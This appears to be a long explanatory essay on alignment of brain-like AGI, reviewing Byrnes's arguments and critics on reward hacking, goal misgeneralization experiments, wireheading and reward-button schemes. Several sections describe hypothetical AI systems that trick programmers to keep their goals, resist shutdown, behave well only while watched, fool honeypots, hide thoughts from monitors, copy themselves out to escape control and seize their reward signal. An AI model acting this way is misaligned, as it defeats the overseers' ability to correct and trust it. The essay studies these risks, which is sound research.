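Goodhart's law is the observation that optimizing a measure of what you want is very different from optimizing what you want. You get plenty of what the measure captures, at the expense of everything else. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, researchers rewarded an AI for points and expected it to race. Instead of following the course, it learned to spin in circles while on fire, collecting points from the same few green blocks.

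The boat did exactly what its reward function rewarded. Byrnes argues that no principled line separates a loophole from a clever solution that the designer hadn't thought of. People use reinforcement learning because they want it to find winning moves they didn't expect, and the same search also finds loopholes.

A more intelligent system would know that the researchers had wanted a race, but it might not want one itself. Byrnes borrows a thought experiment from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which aliens prove that they created humanity and meant us to eat our children. We would understand their intention and fight them anyway. A designer could try to reward the system for adopting its designer's intentions, but would face the same problem when writing the code for that reward.

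In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes expects literal-minded failures to return in systems that learn mainly from reward, because people write reward functions in code rather than ordinary language. These worries seem dated because chatbots mostly follow instructions in a common-sense way, but he attributes this to imitation of human text.

The boat's designers can fix the fault easily enough by adding rewards for passing points along the course, or deleting the green blocks, and then retraining the system. Byrnes calls this the usual agent debugging loop and credits it with much of the field's success. The loop works only if the designers notice the fault and the system doesn't stop them from correcting it.

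### Why a system might resist correction

An AGI could resist a change to its goals even if its programmer never wrote any code about self-preservation. Suppose an AGI wants to cure cancer and sees its programmer open her laptop to give it a different goal. Its Thought Generator proposes letting her do it. The world model predicts that the AGI would then stop working on cancer, which makes a cure less likely, so the thought gets a low valence and the system drops it. The next thought is to trick her into leaving the goal alone. That makes a cure more likely, so the system keeps the thought, which leads to others about how to do it.

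This is an example of instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to lead to the same means. Whether a system's goal is to cure cancer or design a better solar cell, it has reason to avoid being shut down, keep its goal unchanged, gain money and influence, and copy itself.

The tendency to seek power and resources comes from preferences about the future, particularly the distant future, because power and resources take time to become useful. Preferences about the present action, such as a dislike of lying itself, don't produce it. Neither does a preference for corrigibility, which means that people remain able to correct the system or switch it off.

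An invented calculation shows how the two kinds of preference can interact, and why a fixed dislike of deception works only while the stakes are small enough. Suppose the AGI values a cure at 100 and puts the chance of one at 30% if it keeps its goal and 10% if it accepts a change to it. Accepting the change is worth 10. A trick that works half the time gives a 20% chance of a cure and is worth 20, so the AGI tries it. If the AGI also dislikes deception by 15, the trick is worth only 5 and it accepts the change. But if it values a cure at 1,000, the trick is worth 200 − 15 = 185 and accepting the change is worth 100, so it tries the trick despite disliking deception.

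A designer could try to leave out all preferences about the future. Byrnes thinks such a system would achieve little and would lose out to a less cautious company's product. People have preferences about the future alongside other kinds and have still built science and a global economy, so he thinks an AGI with a mixture might also be capable, though nobody yet knows how to produce a safe mixture.

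Debugging the reward function eventually stops working because of instrumental convergence. Just as a person who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch, an AGI that expects its programmers to change its goal can plan around the change, for instance by behaving well while they watch. Until systems can plan this way, companies can keep improving their products and profits without solving the problem.

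### How punishing lies can teach concealment

In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes argues that every behaviorist reward will eventually produce a brain-like AGI that schemes. He means that it will pretend to be cooperative while looking for a chance to escape control or do something terrible. A system that never finds a chance, and so always behaves well, still counts as scheming. His argument has roughly five steps:

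1. A behaviorist reward can't distinguish honest success from deception that nobody detects.
2. No supervisor catches every violation, including the borderline ones, so the system will sometimes break a rule and gain by it.
3. The critic learns whatever predicts reward, and "breaking rules is bad if I get caught" predicts it better than "breaking rules is bad".
4. The preference generalizes from small violations to large ones. Almost any goal becomes easier with a "friend on the outside", meaning a secret copy of the system on the internet that gathers money and power by any means. The copy could buy computing power for a system that wants to win video games, or hire ghostwriters for one that wants to produce a great scientific paper.
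5. The system therefore wants to release such a copy if it can get away with it, and will deny this if anyone asks.

Suppose a lie gains the system 10, detection costs it 50, and an honest answer earns 0. If p is the chance of detection, then:

expected reward for lying = 10 − 50 × p

Lying pays whenever p is below 20%. The designer can improve detection or raise the penalty:

| Chance of detection | Expected reward, penalty 50 | Expected reward, penalty 500 |
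|---|---|---|
| 40% | −10 | −190 |
| 20% | 0 | −90 |
| 5% | +7.5 | −15 |
| 1% | +9.5 | +5 |
| 0% | +10 | +10 |

A penalty of 500 lowers the threshold from 20% to 2%, which would prevent many lies. But a lie that can't be detected is still worth 10, so no penalty would make this system turn it down, as an honest system would.

Raising the average detection rate may not be enough either. Suppose supervisors check half the answers closely and catch 75% of the lies in them, but skim the rest and catch only 5%. They catch 40% of lies overall, so with a penalty of 50, a critic that can't distinguish closely checked answers from skimmed ones learns a value of −10 for lying. A critic that can distinguish them learns −27.5 for the closely checked answers and +7.5 for the skimmed ones. Byrnes's predictors would learn such differences automatically.

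The first two steps are hard to dispute, and the third is plausible for a capable learner that has had some undetected successes. The fourth has the least support, because going from giving a flattering answer to secretly copying itself onto the internet takes a good deal of generalization, and nobody has observed a brain-like AGI generalize that far. Byrnes concedes that his basic argument isn't airtight, since reinforcement learning often fails to find the strategy that would earn the most reward. In *Self-dialogue*, an earlier and much longer version, he wrote that the question had confused him for a long time.

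### Objections to the scheming argument

One proposal is to set honeypots, which are fake chances to misbehave, and punish the system for taking them. Byrnes recommends honeypots as a check but doubts they can change what the system wants. A prisoner who is harshly punished for several escape attempts still wants to be free, and would leave if the guards were gone. Similarly, the system learns from a honeypot that this particular opportunity was a trap, not that real opportunities to misbehave are bad. The analogy is a little unfair, because the prisoner wanted freedom before anyone punished him. A system that met honeypots before it had ever gained from breaking a rule might not form the desire at all. But a few undetected violations would be enough to start the desire, and Byrnes's argument would then apply.

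Byrnes argues that if MuZero's critic can learn that the ghosts in Pac-Man are dangerous except when they turn blue, a far more capable critic can learn that rule-breaking is bad except when nobody will notice. Training might favour "follow the rules" without the exception because it is simpler, but he replies that simplicity matters only when the evidence doesn't decide between the two.

Another weakness of learned approval models is that they often give strange outputs for unfamiliar inputs. A designer could penalize anything unfamiliar, but Byrnes points out that this would also suppress original ideas. A reader of his post suggested subtracting five times the model's uncertainty from its estimate of the reward. For example, an idea with an estimated reward of 20 and an uncertainty of 6 would score −10. If a small, safe experiment cut the uncertainty to 1, the same idea would score 15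 and the system could go ahead. This is a sensible remedy when the model lacks information. It would help less if the system had learned to fool the people who label the examples, because the model's estimates would then be wrong but have low uncertainty.

Byrnes had argued that AI assistants couldn't solve the problem because they would always miss some violations. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who raised some of the strongest objections, replied that assistants only have to be good enough that the system in training can't systematically exploit them. He accused Byrnes of treating hostile AI as perfect and helpful AI as flawed. Shah added that designers could start with a trustworthy human overseer and use each trustworthy assistant to help oversee the next. Byrnes accepted the point about starting with a human as a valid reply to what he had written, and he revised the post. It now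 grants that assistants might keep an equally powerful system from going too far towards scheming.

He still thinks the system would want to escape. He compares it to a child who gets a thrill from climbing a play structure and decides he would like to go to outer space. It is easy to stop the child from going, but preventing the desire would have required keeping him off every hill and tree. He is defending a narrower claim than most readers would take from the word "scheming". A system that wants to escape but never can is a serious problem for its designer, though a much smaller one than a system that gets out.

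Shah also argued that training reinforces only behavior that leads to reward within a limited period. If the period is short, secretly gathering power won't lead to reward in time, so Shah thought Byrnes should call scheming possible rather than inevitable. Byrnes answered that a planner's horizon doesn't depend on the length of its training episodes, and gave the example of his ten-year-old son, who has a thirty-year career plan. This is a good answer for Byrnes's own design, where a thought about the distant future gets its valence from the concepts in it. Shah's point is stronger for the many current systems that learn differently.

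### The reward button

A designer might avoid having to specify good behaviour by making the AGI want a person to press a button, then promising to press it in return for useful work. In *Reward button alignment* (2025), Byrnes calls this a terrible plan that people will be tempted to try. But he expects that the AGI would come to want the button pressed, because after a few presses it would act like an addictive drug. The AGI should see each press on video, so that credit assignment links the reward to the press. Any competing rewards should be weak or switched off.

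Such a system could do a lot of work. Byrnes imagines giving it $100,000 and promising to press the button if he can later withdraw $1 billion. After the withdrawal, he would wait a year before pressing it, while lawyers and accountants looked for anything illegal or underhanded. He wouldn't need to understand how the AGI made the money.

An AGI rewarded by the press of a button wants the button pressed rather than the work done, just as a liar wants to avoid getting caught rather than to be honest. If honest work leads to a press 60% of the time, and trying to seize the button or manipulate its owner succeeds 5% of the time, the AGI works honestly. If it becomes capable enough to raise that 5% to 90%, it tries to seize the button or manipulate its owner, although its motives haven't changed. It would then probably want to get rid of most or all people, since they might interfere with the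 button.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested a more secure version in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The rewards would be secret strings of numbers that their owners could destroy if the AI tried to seize them. The first string would provide 99% of all the satisfaction the AI could ever get, the second 99% of the remainder, and so on, so the AI would have little reason to risk the next string for the sake of later ones. Bostrom reckoned that the AI would cooperate if rebelling carried at least a 2% risk of losing the next string and cooperating carried less than 1%. He recognized that the AI might not trust people to hand over the strings, which would make cooperating seem riskier. Byrnes considers the strings only marginally better than a button on a wall, and notes that nobody knows how to give an AI such precise preferences.

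The designers could also hide the button from the AGI. After it sends an email, they pause it while they read and score the email, and the reward arrives as soon as the AGI resumes. To the AGI, sending a good email simply feels satisfying. One reader connected this with an essay by the AI researcher Alex Turner. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that an AI rewarded each time it puts rubbish in a bin may come to value tidying and avoid the button, because pressing it could change its values. Byrnes agrees that an AGI won't inevitably want the button, but he expects the AGI with the hidden button to value seeming to do the task well, because that is what its judges reward.

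The designers could also use the reward button briefly, to get the AGI to find a better way of aligning AGIs. But they would then be rewarding the AGI for a plan that convinces them, and experts already disagree about which plans would work. Two copies of the AGI could criticize each other's plans, but both would benefit from getting control of the buttons.

### Whether a planner would be callous

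Byrnes makes a broader argument in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. By "ruthless" he means that the system would lie, cheat and steal whenever that helped it, and wouldn't care whether anyone lived or died. The steps are:

1. A system that founds companies or invents new sciences can't be choosing its actions at random, so something must explain how it finds the right ones.
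2. Only two explanations work in practice. The system either searches for actions that bring about outcomes it wants, which Byrnes calls consequentialism, or imitates skilled people.
3. Imitation tends to reproduce human restraint, but it can't take a system far beyond what people already know.
4. A superintelligence will therefore depend on consequentialism, whether it is a new kind of AI or a modified language model.
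5. Consequentialism is ruthless by default, because the search uses any means that works. Nobody knows what to add to the reward to prevent this.

To support the third step, Byrnes imagines millions of language models sealed in a box with a virtual world for thousands of years. Human societies produced language, science and industry with no outside help. He doubts that the models could do anything similar without a rule for deciding which new ideas to keep. That rule would have to judge ideas by their results, and over the centuries its influence would far outweigh whatever the models had learned from human text. In July 2026 he still argued that language models get most of their ability from imitation. His conclusion doesn't depend on this, because he expects any system that gets past the limits of imitation to be ruthless.

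Several readers objected that people plan towards outcomes and mostly aren't ruthless. Byrnes agrees but attributes the lack of ruthlessness to innate social drives, so his prediction is about AIs whose designers add nothing comparable. Others asked why there should be only two explanations. He replied that conventional programming is a third but probably wouldn't lead to superintelligence, and that if another approach looked promising, many people would be working on it and he would have heard. That is a weak reason for a step so important to his argument.

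One critic thought it more than 50% likely that an AI's good character would survive long periods of further learning if developers kept training for it. People interpret new experiences through their existing values, which often strengthens those values, and an AI could likewise check new lessons against its own character. Byrnes answered that open-ended learning needs some standard of success to keep it on track, and that the system would end up ruthlessly maximizing that standard. The critic replied that the standard could include the character check. Neither has shown how such a system would behave after years of learning.

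Another critic argued that pretending to care about one's friends while exploiting them usually fails, because people read each other well and two stories are hard to maintain. Developers can watch an AI far more closely than friends watch each other. Byrnes doesn't think two stories are hard to maintain, since people easily switch from discussing a television character to discussing the actor. He thinks lying is tiring for most people because they feel bad about it. If developers detected scheming inside the system and trained against what they saw, he expects the system would learn to hide its thoughts.

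Perhaps the best objection to Byrnes's case for ruthlessness is that a planner maximizes its own learned estimate of value, which could depend on concepts such as keeping promises. Byrnes's own model allows this. Planning alone is therefore not enough to make a system callous, and the outcome depends on what the reward trains the critic to value. Byrnes refers to his scheming argument to explain why the obvious rewards would train it to value the wrong things, so his case has the same weak point about generalization.

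He has said he would "DEFINITELY feel confused" if a company trained a language model from random initial weights, using only reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and the model didn't turn out ruthless. He did not promise to change his mind if that happened.

### Rewards that depend on what the system is thinking

A reward can depend on the system's thoughts without making the system safer, as a reward for curiosity does. A new system may need curiosity, because a learner that explores only for points can go a very long time without earning any. Researchers had this problem with the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, and rewards for novelty helped them solve it. Byrnes suspects that an AGI would never become very capable without a drive like this.

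A capable AGI that is still curious might pursue its curiosity at the expense of people. In Byrnes's example, an AGI fascinated by the digits of pi might cover the Earth with computers to calculate more of them. He thinks designers could switch curiosity off once the system is intelligent enough to seek knowledge as a means to its other goals, but it is hard to know when to do so. Engineers would normally find the best moment by trying several, but if they switch curiosity off too late, the system could deceive them or escape from the test.

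A fear signal can likewise depend on what a system predicts. *Brain-SAD* (Rong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives a simulated car a fear signal modeled on the brain's fear circuits. Before acting, the car predicts the next few moments of traffic and computes fear from the chance of a collision and the uncertainty of the prediction. It weighs expected reward against expected fear when fear is mild, but when fear is strong, a separate emergency policy takes over and brakes based on the most dangerous nearby vehicle.

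At the busiest of three simulated intersections, the car avoided a collision in 97.1% of runs and took 28.1 seconds on average. The next-safest method avoided a collision in 96.7% of runs and took 31.6 seconds. The 0.4-point gain in safety was smaller than the variation between rounds of training. The fear signal had a clearer effect at an easier intersection, where the emergency policy on its own avoided a collision in 93.3% of runs with its fear-based limits and 82.0% without them.

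The car also drove closer to other vehicles. At the busiest intersection, its median time to collision, a measure of safety margin, was 1.10 seconds. The most cautious competing method had a median of 1.57 seconds but took 47.3 seconds to get through. Rong and colleagues describe the car's driving as somewhat aggressive but acceptable. The fear signal learned from collisions, not near misses, so the car had little reason to keep a wide margin. The experiment can't test for scheming, because the car had no way to hide a crash.

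Byrnes's main hope for an AGI that could hide its misdeeds is a reward that responds to its motives. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien* (2025), he proposes that people have something of this kind, which he calls Approval Reward, and that it helps explain why they aren't always ruthless. But a reader of the scheming post asked whether the same argument would apply to any imperfect reward of this type. A system punished for deceptive thoughts might learn to avoid only the thoughts that get detected and go on deceiving. Byrnes partly agreed. He said the argument clearly applies to some rewards that depend on thoughts, including curiosity, and that he had not yet explained in detail why it shouldn't apply to others.

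## Checking what the system has learned to want

Even if a reward function gives high reward exactly when the system does what its designer intended, the system still chooses plans by the critic's learned estimate, which may not match the reward. Inner alignment means that the critic rates a plan as highly as the reward function would rate its result. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when a system stays competent in new circumstances but pursues the wrong goal.

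### Values that fit the same past

Suppose an AGI looks after a greenhouse, and its reward function correctly returns 10 for a bench of healthy plants and 0 for anything else. So far, every bench of healthy plants has also looked green. The critic could have learned to value either feature:

| Plan | Reward | Critic that values healthy plants | Critic that values a green bench |
|---|---|---|---|
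| Water the seedlings | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Cure the mildew | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Let the plants die and turn brown | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New plan: put out plastic plants | Not yet tried | 0 | 10 |

Both critics have predicted every past reward perfectly, so more training of the same kind won't change either of them. If the critic adds up a weight for each feature, any two weights that sum to 10 also fit the past rewards. A critic that starts with both weights at zero and corrects them equally ends up with 5 and 5, so it values the plastic plants at 5.

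If the system tried the plastic plants, it would get no reward and the critic would start to correct its estimate. This is good enough for mistakes that do little harm, but not for a plan the system can carry out only once, such as disabling everyone who could switch it off. Byrnes argues in *The technical alignment problem* that ambiguity is especially serious for an AGI because it will keep thinking of things it has never done. The critic can evaluate a new idea only by matching pieces of it to old thoughts, so its estimates become less reliable as the system's ideas become more novel.

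Reading the predictors doesn't solve this. Byrnes suggests giving each built-in drive its own predictor, so that people can see which drive makes a plan attractive. But if the predictor for the plant drive had learned to respond to green benches, it would give the plastic plants a score of 10, and a supervisor who saw only the scores would approve the plan. Byrnes recognizes that whether to trust such scores is essentially the inner alignment problem again.

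### Agents that learned the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) contains the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. The best-known example uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. The reward function was correct throughout, but during training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

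Other games produced similar results. An agent trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner kept going to that corner when the cheese was moved. Another agent earned reward by opening chests, each of which used up a key, and was trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it treated collecting keys as something like a goal in itself, going out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

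Langosco and colleagues tried to distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence by comparing two explanations of an agent's path through a small grid, that it was heading for some particular square or that it had no aim. The probability that it was heading for a square was 0.9999 when an agent went to where the goal used to be, and 0.07 when an agent got stuck after the experimenters moved its starting point. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds.

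The experimenters also examined the CoinRun agent's critic, using 950 images from different stages of the game. The critic gave much higher values to the end of a level than to anywhere else, and the coin made no discernible difference. The actor had learned something else, because when the end wall was made permeable, the agent walked through it all 114 times it got there, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. A planner that chose each step by this critic's scores would presumably have stopped at the wall. A designer who inspects only the critic, or only the behaviour, could therefore be wrong about what the system will do.

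More varied training helps. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. When Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough. In the follow-up paper *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with a different learning algorithm kept learning in the changed levels without any information about reward there, and it generalized correctly.

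### Finding the cases that tell goals apart

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) varied the share of training levels in which the right goal and a proxy goal called for different behaviour. In two of their three maze games, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until that share reached about 10%. In the third, 1% was enough for the system to learn the right goal.

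They also proved that rare cases may not be enough to rule out the wrong goal. Suppose the best possible average score is 1, and training stops once the agent is within 0.05 of it. If only 3% of levels distinguish the right goal from the wrong one, an agent that fails all of them loses at most 0.03, so training can stop while the agent still has the wrong goal. The theorem shows only that this can happen, and other features of the training may still favour the right goal.

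One remedy for wrong goals uses *regret*, the difference between the best possible score on a level and the agent's score. A second program finds levels with high regret and trains the agent on them. If an agent meant to reach the cheese always runs to the corner, the program will favour levels where the cheese is elsewhere. In theory, an agent whose worst regret is close to the lowest achievable can't have a wrong goal that greatly lowers its score on any available level.

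The results depended on how well the program could estimate the best possible score. The strongest version, which calculated that score exactly, worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was informative. A more realistic version used the highest score the agent had reached on the level. In the game with keys and chests, one method using this estimate did worse than ordinary training, because the agent seldom reached a high score by luck, so the program underestimated the agent's regret.

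Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the designer can train the agent on the informative levels and that the reward is still correct on those levels. Both assumptions are reasonable for cheese in a maze. For an AGI, the most informative case might be a real chance to escape human control, which nobody could safely include in training. A capable system might recognize a fake one.

### Credit for the wrong concept

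Ambiguity can leave the critic with the wrong value even when the system perceives everything correctly. Credit assignment can also fail because the system misunderstands what happened. In Byrnes's example, Tessa punches him in the stomach, but he mistakes her for her identical twin, Jessa, and afterwards feels nervous around Jessa. Many human superstitions probably form in a similar way, as when someone wins a prize and credits their lucky underwear.

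The timing of credit assignment also matters. Suppose someone is walking down the street thinking about last night's television when a stranger punches them in the back. If the brain assigned credit to whatever they were thinking at that instant, they would learn to fear the programme. Byrnes thinks the brain usually avoids this by turning attention to the blow before it assigns credit. An AGI would need a similar arrangement, or it would learn to fear and want things it happened to be thinking about when a punishment or reward arrived.

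A designer can also limit which concepts are eligible for credit. Rats readily learn to freeze at a sound that comes before a shock and to feel sick at a taste that comes before nausea, but they don't readily link tastes with shocks or sounds with nausea. Byrnes suggests that the predictor for nausea receives signals about taste but not about sound. This method would be harder to use for a goal like honesty, because the designer would have to know which part of a learned world model represents honesty.

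Sometimes the system hasn't yet learned the right concept. A greenhouse system that doesn't know what makes a plant healthy can only credit rewards to something simpler, such as the colour green. If the critic learns to predict every reward correctly from green, there will be no prediction error left to give value to a concept of plant health that the system forms later. The designer would see the system understand plants better and better but still value green things, including green benches.

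Something like this happened in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), the largest recent study of goals in trained agents. Brown and Young trained agents to find an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze, such as a red cross. Of the 108 agents in their main analysis, 12 learned one goal and 96 learned one goal and then a second. They then tested each agent 100 times on each of 276 pairs of objects, including objects with colours and shapes it had never seen in training.

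The agents' choices were consistent enough to predict. Brown and Young used three quarters of the object pairs to give each object a score for each agent. In 89.73% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. After training on a second goal, the agents kept some preference for features of the first. If the two goals shared a feature, that feature gained value, and the new feature gained much less than it would have otherwise. Reversing the order of the two goals could substantially change the agent's final preferences.

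Their agents mostly generalized by shape. In an earlier test by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, so colour mattered more. It would therefore be risky to assume that the feature that matters most to one kind of agent will matter most to another. But the preferences are not arbitrary, since Brown and Young could predict an agent's choices in new mazes quite well from its training history by simulating how a few hidden variables would change during training.

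None of these agents plans with a learned world model, so the experiments can't show how often a brain-like AGI would acquire the wrong goal. But they do show that a correct reward function isn't enough, and that a designer has to consider the order of training as well as the final reward.

### When a goal loses its meaning

Even a goal that starts out right can change when a system's world model changes. For example, someone who has spent years trying to get into heaven may stop believing that heaven exists, and then the goal no longer makes sense. AI safety researchers call this an ontological crisis, because it changes what basic kinds of things a mind believes exist.

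Byrnes imagines an AGI whose goal is to do what its human supervisor wants. At first, it thinks of the supervisor as a single rational agent, so the goal seems clear. Later it learns that the supervisor has contradictory wishes, which vary with the situation and arise from a brain made of neurons. It may still have the same goal, but it is no longer obvious what that goal means.

The change can come at any time. In another of his examples, an AGI has been scrupulously helpful for seven years when it reads a philosophy book and concludes that everything is conscious. After adapting its old values to this view, it might value people's lives no more than rocks. Nobody could predict this from its record, because until then it really did have the intended goal.

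A smaller change in the world could cause the same trouble. Byrnes argues in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) that a concept such as helpfulness is a loose bundle of associations, which can conflict in a new situation. For example, a helpful AGI might have to decide whether to talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith. People faced with such a question think it over and notice how each answer makes them feel. According to Byrnes, this is why "human flourishing" seems to us to extend so easily to new cases. An AGI without similar moral reactions would have nothing equivalent to guide it.

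One reader replied that Anthropic's Claude models already reason in detail about fairly unfamiliar moral cases, and that people learn much of their morality from culture. Byrnes had already addressed part of this in his post, where he noted that the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so strange scenarios may not be new to a language model. The reply is still a fair objection to the idea that only innate drives could guide moral judgment in unfamiliar cases. A brain-like AGI that had read the same texts would know what people think about these cases, but it might not care.

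### A system that manages its own learning

Most of these faults would be less serious if the designer could always correct them with more training. But an AGI that cares about the future has a reason to keep its goals unchanged, so it may want to control what it learns. Byrnes compares such a system to a man leading a long disarmament project who turns down a drug that would make him blissfully content with the world as it is.

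The simplest way for an AGI to resist changes to its desires is to avoid experiences that would cause them, just as Byrnes has never smoked because he doesn't want to become addicted. He calls this deliberate incomplete exploration. An AGI could also edit its own code to lower its learning rate, or choose its thoughts carefully when reward arrives, so that a different concept gets the credit. A designer might notice that the system kept finding reasons not to do some tasks, or that some of its values had stopped changing despite new rewards.

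An AGI's preferences about its own preferences affect how it tries to change itself. For an AGI that people want to obey the law, Byrnes asks whether it values obeying the law and whether it values being the kind of system that values obeying the law. If it has the first value but not the second, it will try to get rid of its respect for the law. In the opposite case, it may try to acquire that respect, and the designer should let it.

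He expects the two answers to agree in most cases, because a system that wants to obey the law has reason to want that desire, which makes it more likely to obey. People often have conflicting preferences of this kind, but he thinks the conflict nearly always involves pride or shame about how others see them.

If the system already had good values, the same resistance would help by protecting them. Early on, however, an AGI has poor values but isn't capable enough to interfere with its training. By the time it is capable enough, it has to approve of people correcting it. Byrnes calls this transition a terrifying handoff, and doesn't think it is realistic to make interference impossible for a very intelligent system. He regards resistance only as a strong default, though. Many people, for example, welcome how their values change as they age, although cynics might say they are making the best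 of something they can't prevent.

### Seizing the reward signal

An AGI could also learn to want the reward signal itself and take control of it, which is called wireheading. The name comes from experiments in which rats could press a lever to send current through a wire into their brains. Some pressed it for 24 hours without stopping to eat or rest. An AGI could do the equivalent by overwriting the number its reward function outputs. The designer could add a large penalty for this to the reward function, but a successful hack would replace the penalty too.

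An AGI that planned to wirehead could be dangerous even if wireheading would leave it unable to do anything else. Before it began, it would expect people to notice and repair it, so it would have a reason to take control of its surroundings first, or to build another AI to guard it.

Wireheading creates a dilemma for inner alignment. Suppose honest work earns a reward of 10, while hacking the reward signal would set it to 1,000,000. A critic that perfectly predicted future reward would give the hack a value of 1,000,000, and the system would carry it out. A critic that gave the hack a value of −5 would keep the system working honestly, but its prediction would be far too low. The system would then be inner-misaligned by definition.

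Byrnes avoids the dilemma by no longer aiming for perfect inner alignment. The critic has an estimate of which plans are good, and each round of learning changes it. He calls a change good if it brings the estimate closer to what the designer intended. A change that raises the estimated value of the plan "I will secretly hack into my own Steering Subsystem" is therefore bad, even though it improves the critic's predictions, and the designer should try to prevent it.

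This is the right standard, but it doesn't provide a method. The designer needs learning to shape the critic at the start, when its values are random, but later needs to block particular changes. It helps that a system that had only read about hacking its reward might not want to do it, just as Byrnes has read about cocaine without wanting any. He also hopes for tools that could look inside the system and compare its goals directly with the designer's intention. A further step would be to edit the goals by hand or stop training them altogether.

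The system's existing values also offer some protection. In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like AGI* (2023), Byrnes imagines a supervillain who threatens to blow up the moon. Someone who loves the moon wouldn't want to alter their own mind to believe the moon was a paper circle taped to the ceiling, because they would judge that plan by what they value now, which is the real moon. But people deceive themselves about things they care about, so a designer couldn't rely on this completely.

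### Whether reward becomes the goal

Alex Turner gives that protection much more weight. In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argues that reward strengthens the thoughts and habits that led to it, and that this doesn't make reward the goal. Someone who goes for pizza with friends is probably thinking that the shop is nearby and the company will be good. The reward from the taste strengthens those thoughts, but not thoughts about reward, because the person wasn't having any. By the same reasoning, the rubbish-collecting AI in his example would judge the reward button by the value it already placed on tidiness, and leave it alone.

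According to some theorems, a reinforcement learner will end up maximizing its reward. Turner replies that these theorems assume the learner explores far more thoroughly than any real agent would. If they applied to people, everyone would eventually cross the world to take the most rewarding drug.

Turner and Quintin Pope developed these ideas into shard theory. A "shard" is an influence on decisions that is learned from past reward and becomes active in certain situations. For example, a baby who has enjoyed juice may reach for it when it is in view and forget about it when it isn't. On this theory, a person's values are a large collection of shards, some of which come to apply very widely, and an AI's values would grow in much the same way.

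*When is reward ever the optimization target?*, a question on the forum LessWrong, records the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Whether it is depends a good deal on the design. A planner that compares plans using the reward function itself is literally aiming at reward, while one that uses a learned critic is aiming at whatever the critic has learned to rate highly. Turner's essay is mainly about a simpler kind of agent, which learns which actions to repeat and doesn't plan ahead.

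Byrnes agrees with Turner that an AGI would judge plans by its present values, not by how much reward it expected, and that it would usually want to keep those values. But he expects reward to have a stronger and more lasting effect, so he thinks a few presses of its reward button would make an AGI want the button pressed. In *Reward button alignment*, he calls this inner alignment on "easy mode", because a press is an obvious event that comes just before every reward. A desire to be helpful would be much harder to produce.

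The two disagree partly about which concept gets the credit. If a person presses the button every time the AI tidies up, tidying and the press predict reward equally well. If the person sometimes forgets, tidying occasionally brings no reward, while every press still does. A critic that adds up weights would then gradually move all the value from tidying to the press. This favours Byrnes's prediction for an AGI that can see the button, unless by then it values tidying enough to avoid the experiences that would cause this shift.

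A reader pointed out that drug addicts often want to stop wanting the drug, so an AGI might treat its desire for the button as foreign and remove that desire. Byrnes replied that addicts feel this way because they have other drives, whereas his plan for the button would switch off the AGI's other drives first. His reply implies that an AGI that kept several strong drives might behave more as Turner expects.

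They also disagree about the long run. Turner expects a system to form values early and then protect them. Byrnes expects continued learning to make the critic match the reward function more closely, including its mistakes, unless something stops it. He attributes goal misgeneralization to updating the system's desires too little, and exploitation of the reward function's flaws to updating them too much. The persistence of early goals in Brown and Young's mazes fits Turner's view better, but their agents had only two stages of training and could not tamper with their reward signal.

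Turner has since become less confident about one part of his argument. A language model already knows what reward is before reinforcement learning begins, so it may have thoughts about reward that training could strengthen. The same would be true of a brain-like AGI that had learned about the world from videos before its first reward. Turner still predicts that standard training won't produce a system that tampers with its reward signal and reliably prefers reward to finishing its task. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead a Claude model step by step towards rewriting its own reward function, and the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. Models find unintended ways to pass tests much more often, but he points out that this doesn't show they want the reward signal.

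An experiment on a planning agent with a learned critic could distinguish between the two views. The experimenters would press a button to reward copies of the agent for tidying, letting only some copies see the button. Each copy would then choose between a tidy room with no press and a press with no tidying. Byrnes's account predicts that copies that saw the button would choose the press after only a few rewards. On Turner's account, those that had learned to value tidiness first should choose the tidy room, and keep choosing it after much more training.

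## Modelling the reward on human social drives

Most people care about at least some others, even though their brains learn from reward. Byrnes attributes this concern for others to built-in social drives. If he is right, a designer could try to find the circuits behind those drives, work out what they compute, and write an adapted version into an AGI's reward function.

*Cross Fertilizing Empathy from Brain to Machine as a Value Alignment Strategy* (Gonier and Adduci, 2023) argues that moral decisions require empathy and that researchers should base their algorithms on how empathy works in the brain. Byrnes goes further by proposing a particular circuit.

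The plan assumes that people really do care about others. La Rochefoucauld disagreed, holding that even the most selfless love is a bargain from which we hope to gain. In *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (National Humanities Center, 2009), the psychologist Dan Batson argues instead that concern for someone in need produces a motive whose ultimate goal is that person's welfare. In Byrnes's model, a built-in reward creates the motive, but the person then wants a friend's welfare itself, just as the taste of cake creates a desire for cake.

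### How built-in code could recognize a feeling

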